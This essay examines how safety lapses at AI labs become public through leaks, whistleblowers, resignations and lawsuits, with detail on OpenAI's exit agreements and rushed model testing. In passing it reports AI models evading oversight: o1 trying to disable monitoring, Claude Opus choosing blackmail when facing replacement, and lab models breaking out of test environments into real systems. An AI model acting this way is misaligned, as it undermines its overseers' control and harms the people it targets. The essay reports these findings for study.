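# Leaks, whistleblowers and departures as sources on AI lab safety

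## How safety problems at AI labs become public

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and decide when a model is safe enough to use or sell, and they do nearly all of this in private. Sometimes a lab has a safety lapse, meaning that it fails to take a precaution it promised or that a careful developer would take. Outsiders usually learn of a lapse later, if at all, and often from an insider (a current or former employee or contractor). Much of the best-known evidence about how carefully the labs behave comes from leaked documents, resignation statements, open letters and disputes over dismissals.

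That evidence comes from episodes, which are publicly known events that people cite as signs of a lab's care or carelessness. Lapses that nobody reports never become episodes, and some well-known episodes turn out not to involve a lapse.

### What outsiders can see

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, observed that most of what is known about AI developers' practices comes from their own deliberate disclosures, and that employees reveal information only in exceptional circumstances. The report drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. They averaged 47% for openness about a model's risks and 31% for openness about what they do to reduce those risks. Outsiders could not tell whether the leading labs had certain security protections,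 such as systems to detect theft by employees.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a lab has tested a model until it publishes the results. Google had told the Biden White House that it would publish reports for all significant new models, yet in spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results. During those weeks, as the newsletter Transformer pointed out in *We need to know what's happening with AI*, it was unclear whether Google had done any safety testing. The delay may not have broken Google's commitment, which arguably set no deadline.

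Labs also use their own models internally, often for months before the public gets them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Apollo Research, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), called the governance of such systems "a critical blind spot". The evaluator METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developing and using a powerful model internally can already endanger the public, so testing it only around launch may be too late. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed labs on whether they bring in outside testers before their own staff start using a model widely. One lab said it did, another said it brought them in afterwards, and a third said the outside tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence had come first. These answers are the labs' own accounts. Four of the nine companies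 in the institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Until recently few laws required anything more. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must now publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. Much of the rest goes only to the state. The bill's digest, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), provides for confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the public will get a yearly report on those incidents, but it will be anonymised and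 aggregated, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), so readers will learn roughly how many incidents there were but not which labs had them. The state may also struggle to check what it receives. The Center for AI Safety expects officials to rely on whistleblowers to find out whether companies comply (*AI Safety Newsletter #63*).

### The channels

A lapse can surface in eight main ways, and four of them depend on insiders choosing to speak.

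A leak is an unauthorised release of internal information, usually to a journalist and usually anonymous. In May 2024 the news site Vox used leaked documents to report on OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff risked losing their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) unless they promised not to criticise the company. A contract containing such a promise is called a non-disparagement agreement, and it can cover true statements and public facts. A non-disclosure agreement is narrower and forbids revealing confidential information.

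A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, a board or the public. Some give their names. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

Other insiders explain publicly why they are leaving. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error", a method he no longer thought adequate. Deccan Chronicle ran the story as *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind went public together in June 2024, with an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements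 kept them from voicing concerns about risk.

Lawsuits bring out documents and testimony that companies would otherwise have kept private. In October 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company about a 52-page memo he had sent to board members in 2023. In it, he accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying.

Labs also report safety problems themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

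External evaluators are organisations outside a lab that test its models or review its safety practices. One of them, Apollo Research, tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. When Apollo led the model to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it acted on its goal, the model tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. OpenAI published that figure in its safety report on o1, so many readers learned of the finding from the lab.

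Finally, some safety problems show up in a product's public behavior, so nobody has to leak them. Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, called itself MechaHitler in July 2025, and around the turn of the year it complied when people on the social network X asked it to undress women in photographs. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (2026) describes both incidents. But public incidents like these cannot reveal a stolen model, or a test that a lab skipped without visible consequences.

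News of an episode often passes through several of these channels, so it helps to record which one first made it public. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, cited the summer's break-outs in a public post about the dangers of AI. His post was an insider's statement, but the break-outs first became public through the labs' own disclosure.

### Lapses, opinions and grievances

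Insiders tell the public about specific lapses, their general opinion of AI risk, and how a lab treated its staff. News reports and advocates often conflate these three kinds of claim, though each supports different conclusions.

An allegation of a lapse names something a lab did or failed to do, precisely enough for somebody to check or deny it. Kokotajlo's remark about Bing barely qualifies, because he was passing on what unnamed colleagues believed. It was also his only specific complaint in the article, as the technology newsletter Platformer noted in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a piece on the June 2024 letter. According to the letter, contracts forbade the signatories to say more, which may well explain the thin detail. But a letter with so few particulars would read much the same if the signatories had no lapses to describe.

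Opinions about risk are more common. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying "Neither company is acting responsibly". He accused both of racing towards superintelligence but did not point to a test that either had skipped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend), publicly backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that figure alongside a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. So it seems possible to arrive at roughly Hubinger's number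 without inside knowledge of Anthropic, and the number is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct in particular.

Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger is in a position to know, but whether this amounts to a lapse depends on what one thinks a careful developer would have ready by now. Other statements give readers almost nothing to check. Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in February 2026 that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

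A grievance concerns the employee's own treatment. British law distinguishes grievances from whistleblowing, and the distinction is useful in other countries too. The government guidance *Whistleblowing for employees* lists danger to health and safety and the covering-up of wrongdoing among the reports that the law protects, but excludes bullying, harassment and discrimination unless the case is in the public interest. A single story may contain both a grievance and a safety warning. OpenAI fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 over an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had earlier opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tech Brew (2026). Why OpenAI fired her and whether its child-safety measures were adequate are separate questions,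 and she could be right about one and wrong about the other.

### The argument from lab episodes to inadequate care

People who think an AI catastrophe is very likely cite incidents at AI labs as evidence that the companies are not careful enough to prevent one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not think any team using today's methods could build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without causing a catastrophe. Even if that were possible, they write, it would be almost unavoidable that a company would fumble and get everyone killed, "given the level of competence and seriousness we see today."

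Most of their examples are publicly visible. They point to Grok, which was still identifying as Hitler in the month that xAI won a US defence contract. They consider even the more cautious companies reckless. They say Anthropic changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it cannot meet them, has vague plans, and looks good because observers judge it against other AI companies. They also do not expect the market to eliminate careless companies. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and Boeing's 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, yet both companies still rank among the largest in their industries.

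The outside reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index support part of this. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, although Axios noted that several reviewers were already significantly worried about advanced AI. Grok's praise of Hitler is weaker evidence of indifference. A company has strong commercial and legal reasons to prevent such output, so the failure may mean that the developers cannot control the model well, rather than that they didn't try. That would still worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

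The two men lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which says its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively. Their technical argument for pessimism does not depend on how scrupulous the labs are. The episodes matter more to someone who thinks the technical problem is hard but soluble, because in that view the outcome depends on whether the labs take enough care.

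Ordinary news reporting also contains a milder form of the inference. When Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of highly capable AI remained at OpenAI, Fortune (2024) wrote that the departures mattered because they might indicate how careful the company was being.

### Two questions about the record

Judging the labs' conduct from the known episodes assumes that those episodes are a fair sample of it. It therefore matters what share of them became public through insiders. If most began with a leak or a resignation, the case against the labs depends heavily on the accuracy and motives of a fairly small number of people, and on their freedom to speak. If most began with the labs' own announcements or with product failures that the public could see, the case could be made without those people.

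A lab may have more publicly known safety lapses because it is more open, not because it is more careless. This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises because observers are more likely to see some cases than others. Its size depends on how much labs differ in exposure probability, the chance that a lapse becomes public. Suppose two labs each commit ten lapses in a year. Half the lapses come out at the first lab, where staff argue in public, but only one in ten comes out at the second, where staff keep quiet. The public hears of five lapses at the first lab and one at the second, and concludes that the first is far more careless.

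In May 2025, Anthropic published a test in which its Claude Opus model, placed in a fictional company and facing replacement, frequently chose to blackmail an engineer. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic received a backlash on social media for revealing the result. A lab that ran the same test and kept the result private would have avoided that backlash. Nolan observed that, before Coxon resigned, departing researchers had directed most of their public criticism at OpenAI and little at Anthropic. OpenAI may have been more careless, or its staff may have been more willing to complain in public. Withholding information doesn't always help a company's reputation, though. Three of the four companies that ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 received failing grades, which may be because they take poor care or because the reviewers found so little to give them credit for.

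## OpenAI's exit agreements and other contracts that restrict former staff

Former employees can criticise a company more freely than current ones because it can no longer fire them. For several years, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign exit agreements giving up that freedom. The journalist Kelsey Piper described these agreements in two reports for Vox in May 2024.

### What the documents contained

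Piper (2024), *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, first reported on OpenAI's exit agreement on 17 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned that week. They had led the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike's first public statement was only "I resigned", and outsiders wondered why so few former employees would talk about the company. Piper had seen the exit agreement and offered it as an explanation. It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

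Signing carried a financial risk too. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that appeared soon after Piper's reports, quotes excerpts under which a former employee who broke the agreement would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". The excerpts include no upper limit, so in principle a critical blog post could have led to a claim for more than its writer owned. One person who had signed said that, according to later legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, but few people would want to risk a lawsuit to test that.

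Piper's second report, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and described how OpenAI got people to sign. A separation letter that Vox published gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) if they wanted to keep their vested equity. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study it, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received a reminder that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity."

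One former employee declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him he could not take part in future sales unless he signed. The company based its authority on the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages employees' equity. Those documents gave it absolute discretion over who could sell and allowed it to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone whose employment it had terminated.

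Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but it is uncommon for companies to threaten to take away equity that somebody has already earned. A California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted called the practice "egregious and unusual".

### What a departing employee stood to lose

Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI with $2 million in vested equity and $350,000 in other savings. If she signs the exit agreement, she keeps all $2.35 million but must not criticise the company. If she refuses and OpenAI cancels her equity, she loses about 85% of her wealth. Even if she thinks there is only a one in ten chance of that, refusing costs her $200,000 on average. Refusing preserves her right to criticise OpenAI, which may benefit the public a lot but earns her no money.

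An ordinary severance agreement is much easier to turn down. A company might offer her an extra $75,000 for the same promise, and if she refuses, she misses out on the $75,000 but keeps her $2.35 million. Each side of a contract normally gives the other something, which lawyers call consideration. In exchange for the employee's silence, OpenAI let her keep equity she already owned.

Blocking sales could have nearly the same effect as cancellation. OpenAI was a private company, so its employees could not sell their stakes on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company occasionally lets staff sell to investors. One in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). If OpenAI shut the researcher out of every tender offer, it could truthfully claim that it had taken nothing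 from her, but she could not turn her $2 million on paper into cash.

These figures are close to the real ones for Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later spoke to the New York Times about Microsoft's Bing. He resigned in 2024 because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), and he refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated it would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

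He risked $2 million to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI, although he wrote at the time that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Even after his refusal, he could not reveal confidential things he had seen there, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined. Microsoft denied his allegation about Bing but later reversed its position, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (Office of Senator Warren, 2024).

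When Kokotajlo refused to sign, he could not have known that OpenAI would later promise not to cancel anyone's equity, whether or not they had signed. He may have kept his equity because of that promise.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew

Altman apologised on X on 18 May, the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a message to staff that also leaked to Vox, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and wrote that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

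The documents in Piper's second report made these accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed the separation letter that set out the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether this contradicted his public statement. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know.

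Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he read them closely. Chief executives sign many long legal texts that other people have drafted. If he missed the clauses, his apology was truthful, but he had also unknowingly given his company the power to take back its employees' pay. Kwon's position is more awkward, because the letter he signed stated the condition in plain language and was addressed to the people who stood to lose money.

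In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, added a sworn declaration. Its main charge was that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how involved he was in them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). OpenAI did not comment directly on the charge.

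Markov's declaration appears to add little evidence about what Altman knew. According to The Decoder, Markov concluded that Altman had lied because Altman denied knowing about the agreements and documents with Altman's signature then surfaced. Anyone who had read Vox could have made the same inference. Markov was also working for Anthropic, a competitor, by the time he made the declaration, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. The judge declined to accept the former employees' brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her, so the court did not decide whether Markov was right.

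OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity. This may well be true, but a company rarely has to carry out a threat when nearly everyone complies. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper they understood the promise never to cancel equity to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

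### The release of former staff

On 22 May OpenAI told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The next day it told former staff in writing that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any of their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it was releasing a majority of past employees from the clauses.

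In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. OpenAI did not tell either news outlet how many mutual agreements it had. One guess at the time was that they mostly covered the people who had left to found Anthropic. If so, the exception covered few people, but they knew OpenAI well and were running one of its main competitors.

OpenAI also released former employees on inconsistent terms. Some received an email stating that the company did "not intend to enforce" their agreement, while others were released only from particular clauses. One recipient pointed out that the original contract could only be changed in a document signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email from the company was unclear. Another wanted to announce the release but realised that the agreement still forbade any mention of its existence, so they asked the human resources department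 for permission and got it. Someone else might have stayed silent, or broken the terms without realising.

Around the end of May, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted only five people who had publicly reported being released from non-disparagement agreements, out of more than 500 who may have signed them. The 500 is an estimate from an incomplete list of former staff. Many people on the list may not have wanted to discuss their contracts publicly, but outsiders could not tell them apart from people OpenAI had not released.

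OpenAI also had the power to block former employees from selling their shares. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. Piper noted that the company had still not promised to let people sell if they criticised it or refused to sign. In a July letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI to remove any other provisions it could use to penalise critics, including the power to stop them selling shares.

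Kwon answered the senators on 31 July. According to Warren and Trahan's later summary, he wrote that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees and had written to them again that month. NDTV reported a more limited promise, that OpenAI would not enforce the agreements except in specific cases. The exception for mutual agreements would explain the difference.

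### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

In June 2024 one or more anonymous insiders filed a complaint about the agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. On 1 July they sent its chairman a seven-page letter asking for an investigation. The Washington Post obtained the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office and made it public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

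A financial regulator may seem an odd place to complain about AI safety. But the United States had no AI regulator to go to, and the SEC does enforce a rule against contracts that discourage people from reporting possible securities violations to it. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke the law in four ways:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
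- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that federal law offers to whistleblowers.

Piper had reported limits on public criticism, but the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts also kept staff from talking to the government. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024), the whistleblowers' lawyer called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme. One would expect strong wording from someone in his role. He also asked the SEC to investigate any misconduct that the contracts might have kept employees from revealing, but his public statement did not describe any.

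The letter cited precedents for penalising a company that had already changed its contracts. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording and contact the employees who had signed it. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million for violating the same rule. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

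Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation, and the agency did not comment. An investigation could have produced a finding by a neutral body on what the agreements required and whom they covered, which the public record still lacks. The SEC's rule protects people who report to the SEC, so even a successful complaint would not have given anyone the right to describe a skipped safety test to a journalist.

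Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to request the revised contracts and a list of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how often employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how often it had agreed. The answers would have shown whether OpenAI ever refused permission, but would have missed employees who read the contract and decided not to ask.

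Warren and Trahan followed on 8 August with a longer list of questions and a deadline of 22 August. OpenAI had told senators that its employee handbook now allowed staff to report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked whether the handbook or the employment contract would prevail if the two conflicted. They also asked how many reports OpenAI had received through the anonymous hotline it set up in March 2024, and whether it had punished anyone who used it. They observed that OpenAI's employees appeared to have aired safety concerns publicly only after a product was out. If so, the restrictions may have both reduced criticism and delayed it until it could no longer affect the decision to launch.

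By the time these letters arrived, OpenAI had dropped the clauses that caused the scandal. It did so within a week of the first Vox report, before anyone had filed the complaint with the SEC. Publicity and staff anger seem to have brought about that change without help from a regulator.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. In mid-2024, after the company was publicly accused of making at least some employees sign secret ones, a co-founder posted a statement acknowledging that it had routinely put such clauses in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June because it had come to think they conflicted with its mission. People who had already signed could now say so publicly, and Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised safety concerns.

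According to the co-founder, Anthropic had never made vested equity depend on a signature, and nobody produced evidence otherwise. An Anthropic employee who turned down severance therefore gave up extra money rather than vested equity, like the researcher who passes up $75,000. Companies generally offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so employees who resigned in protest would often have had nothing to sign. The clauses would still have affected people Anthropic dismissed, who may be the most likely to have a complaint.

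The secrecy of Anthropic's agreements was closer to OpenAI's. In the statement, the co-founder expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his was clear and explicitly forbade him to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic later released him from it. Another critic asked why the company had not come forward in May, when the OpenAI story broke, instead of waiting until somebody accused it. By then, Anthropic had been removing the clauses for weeks without announcing it.

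Meta, which also develops advanced AI models, has enforced such a clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, accepted a non-disparagement term in her severance agreement when she left in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a highly critical memoir. Within days Meta obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator, who settles contract disputes outside the courts. The order required her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks about the company. It did not address whether the book was accurate.

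Wynn-Williams still testified before a US Senate subcommittee that April and alleged that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on artificial intelligence. Meta called her testimony false. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty each time she broke the order. Meta said she had signed the agreement voluntarily and had not had to pay anything so far.

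Her publisher had signed no such agreement and went on selling the book, which became a bestseller, so the order did little to keep her claims from the public, though it made them harder for her to defend. The book is mostly about Facebook's conduct in the 2010s and has little bearing on how Meta develops AI. But former employees of any AI lab can see from her case that a company may enforce a clause eight years later, and may be able to demand more money than they would earn by speaking.

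### What the silence of former staff was worth as evidence

In early 2024 OpenAI had hundreds of former employees, many of them in prominent jobs elsewhere, and few criticised it in public. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that outsiders should not take this as a good sign, because people who had signed exit agreements could not even explain why they were quiet.

Contracts that restrict former staff could make silence much weaker evidence that a lab is careful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that ten people with serious safety concerns leave a careless lab, while only one leaves a careful lab. If they are all free to speak and each has a 30% chance of going public, the chance that nobody complains is about 3% at the careless lab and 70% at the careful one. Silence is then about 25 times as likely at the careful lab, so an outsider who hears nothing has good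 reason to feel reassured. Now suppose that a contract cuts each person's chance of speaking to 2%. The chance that nobody complains rises to 82% at the careless lab and 98% at the careful one. Silence is now only 1.2 times as likely at the careful lab, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

It is unclear how much OpenAI's contracts deterred former staff from speaking. One former employee, who had signed one and later worked with the evaluator METR, wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions, and thought other pressures were stronger. Confidentiality agreements already barred criticism based on what employees had seen inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause only added a ban on criticism based on public information. Labs could also retaliate informally, for instance by cooperating less on research or making life harder for a critic's former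 colleagues. Many researchers also wanted outsiders to see them as neutral experts.

This person had sold all their OpenAI equity in 2023 and had not realised that the company could take it back, so the threat put less pressure on them than on somebody with $2 million at stake and a letter giving them seven days. But the point about confidentiality seems right, and Kokotajlo's experience supports it. It also makes the problem larger, because OpenAI left confidentiality agreements in place when it released former staff from non-disparagement, and other labs have such agreements too. A lack of specific allegations from former employees is therefore weak evidence that a lab is careful, even where no one has signed a non-disparagement clause.

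The agreements may also have affected people whose job was to assess OpenAI from outside. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former employees who had not said whether they were free of the terms, some of whom held senior posts at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research. METR's head of research reported that OpenAI had only recently released her. One commenter objected that people in such roles avoid disparaging companies anyway, to avoid looking partisan, and probably did not feel constrained in their official work. Even if that is right, the people relying on their judgement would have wanted to know about the contracts, which had to be kept secret under their own terms.

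The public found out because somebody gave the documents to a journalist. Former staff who had signed the agreement could not mention it, and many current staff did not know they would be asked to sign it. Kokotajlo could talk about it because he had refused to sign, but few others had refused, and only the documents showed how the scheme worked and who had signed it. Kwon's message to staff said the team had noticed the provision a month before the first Vox report. If that is true, OpenAI might have quietly corrected its paperwork even without the leak. New leavers would then have been free to speak, but outsiders would have kept misreading the silence of earlier ones.

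The release also complicates any comparison of OpenAI before and after May 2024. Former employees criticised the company much more openly from that summer on, beginning with the open letter of June 2024. OpenAI may have become more careless around then, but the increase could also be because it had just told most of its former staff that they could complain without losing their equity.

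## Leaked documents and anonymous sources

When Altman wrote in May 2024 that he had not known about the threat to employees' equity, Vox could point to his signature on the documents that allowed it. Few leaks about AI safety are this easy to check. More often, several people describe something to a reporter who agrees to withhold their names, and readers have only the reporter's word that these people were in a position to know.

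### What documents and witnesses can establish

A leaked document is good evidence of what somebody wrote. Sometimes the text itself is the problem, as with a contract that threatens people's equity or a rule that permits something it should forbid, and then there isn't much left to dispute once the company accepts that the text is genuine. A document is weaker evidence of what happened, because memos contain mistakes and people ignore written policies.

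In May 2026 Sutskever confirmed at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that he had written the memo accusing Altman of lying, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). His testimony settled who wrote the memo, but not whether Altman had been honest. Helen Toner, who was on the board that removed Altman, also testified to a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty. She added that the decision to remove him began partly with Sutskever confiding in her, so her view may draw on his.

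Unnamed witnesses can describe things that nobody wrote down, such as pressure to hurry or a decision to keep quiet. But the number of witnesses can mislead. A newspaper might cite "six people familiar with the matter" whether each of them watched executives make a decision or all six heard about it from the same angry colleague. Their agreement is strong evidence in the first case, but in the second they are barely better than one witness.

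The company's reply is often more informative. A company that knows a story is false has a strong reason to deny it in detail. If a company concedes the facts and disputes only their meaning, readers can be fairly confident of the facts. Silence is harder to interpret, because lawyers often advise it whether or not the story is true.

### Meta's chatbot rules and xAI's Project Skippy

The clearest example of a leaked document from another lab came in August 2025, when Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

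Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were errors that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked. But Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. The leak could not show how often chatbots had behaved this way with real children. Meta also declined to give Reuters the revised rules, so the public could not check whether it had fixed them.

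In July 2025 Business Insider reported on internal documents and messages about Project Skippy, for which xAI asked employees to record videos of their faces. The company wanted the recordings to help Grok interpret facial expressions. Some employees were uneasy about signing away rights to their likeness and refused.

The documents are good evidence of Project Skippy's existence and of what xAI asked its staff to accept, but poor evidence of a safety lapse. The project raised questions about employees' privacy and consent, but had no obvious bearing on whether xAI tested its models for dangerous abilities or protected them from theft. Counting it alongside a skipped safety test just because both stories came from inside an AI lab would be a mistake.

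### Safety testing at OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing three unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o before launching it that May. They said some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already chosen a launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

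A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, gave the Post a different account, also anonymously. He agreed that the testing had taken a week and that the schedule had been "squeezed", but he thought a week was enough. He said that in April he had agreed a plan with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. His team had also rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human testers in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

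Both sides agreed that the testing took a week but disagreed about whether that was long enough. Nobody in the story claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous, and the staff who complained had expected it to pass. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but told the Post that the company would allow more time in future. The preparedness team member recalled that "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" The process seems to have fallen short of OpenAI's own standards, even if the model was safe.

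The Financial Times made a similar allegation in April 2025, citing eight people. OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change reckless.

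The comparison with GPT-4 is not entirely fair, because GPT-4 was a big step up from earlier models, and by 2025 OpenAI was releasing new models and updates much more often. The company also attributed some of the time saved to automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*. Automation could plausibly cut weeks of routine work to hours, but it would help less with the slower work of looking for dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

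A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", which are versions of a model that its developers then continue to change. This could leave the public using a model that nobody has fully tested. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It thus confirmed that it tested checkpoints, but outsiders had to take its word that the later changes did not matter.

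Readers could check one further criticism without relying on any of the eight sources. Testers sometimes give a model extra training on a dangerous task to see what a determined misuser could get it to do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model mentioned that GPT-4o could do one biological task after such training, but the report gave no results for newer models. This omission supports the claim that testing had become less thorough.

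Other outlets repeated the Financial Times story without adding new witnesses. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reduced it to a change from months to days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* later included it in a timeline of worrying events before an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. A reader of several of these pieces might think several organisations had confirmed the claim, but they all relied on the same eight people.

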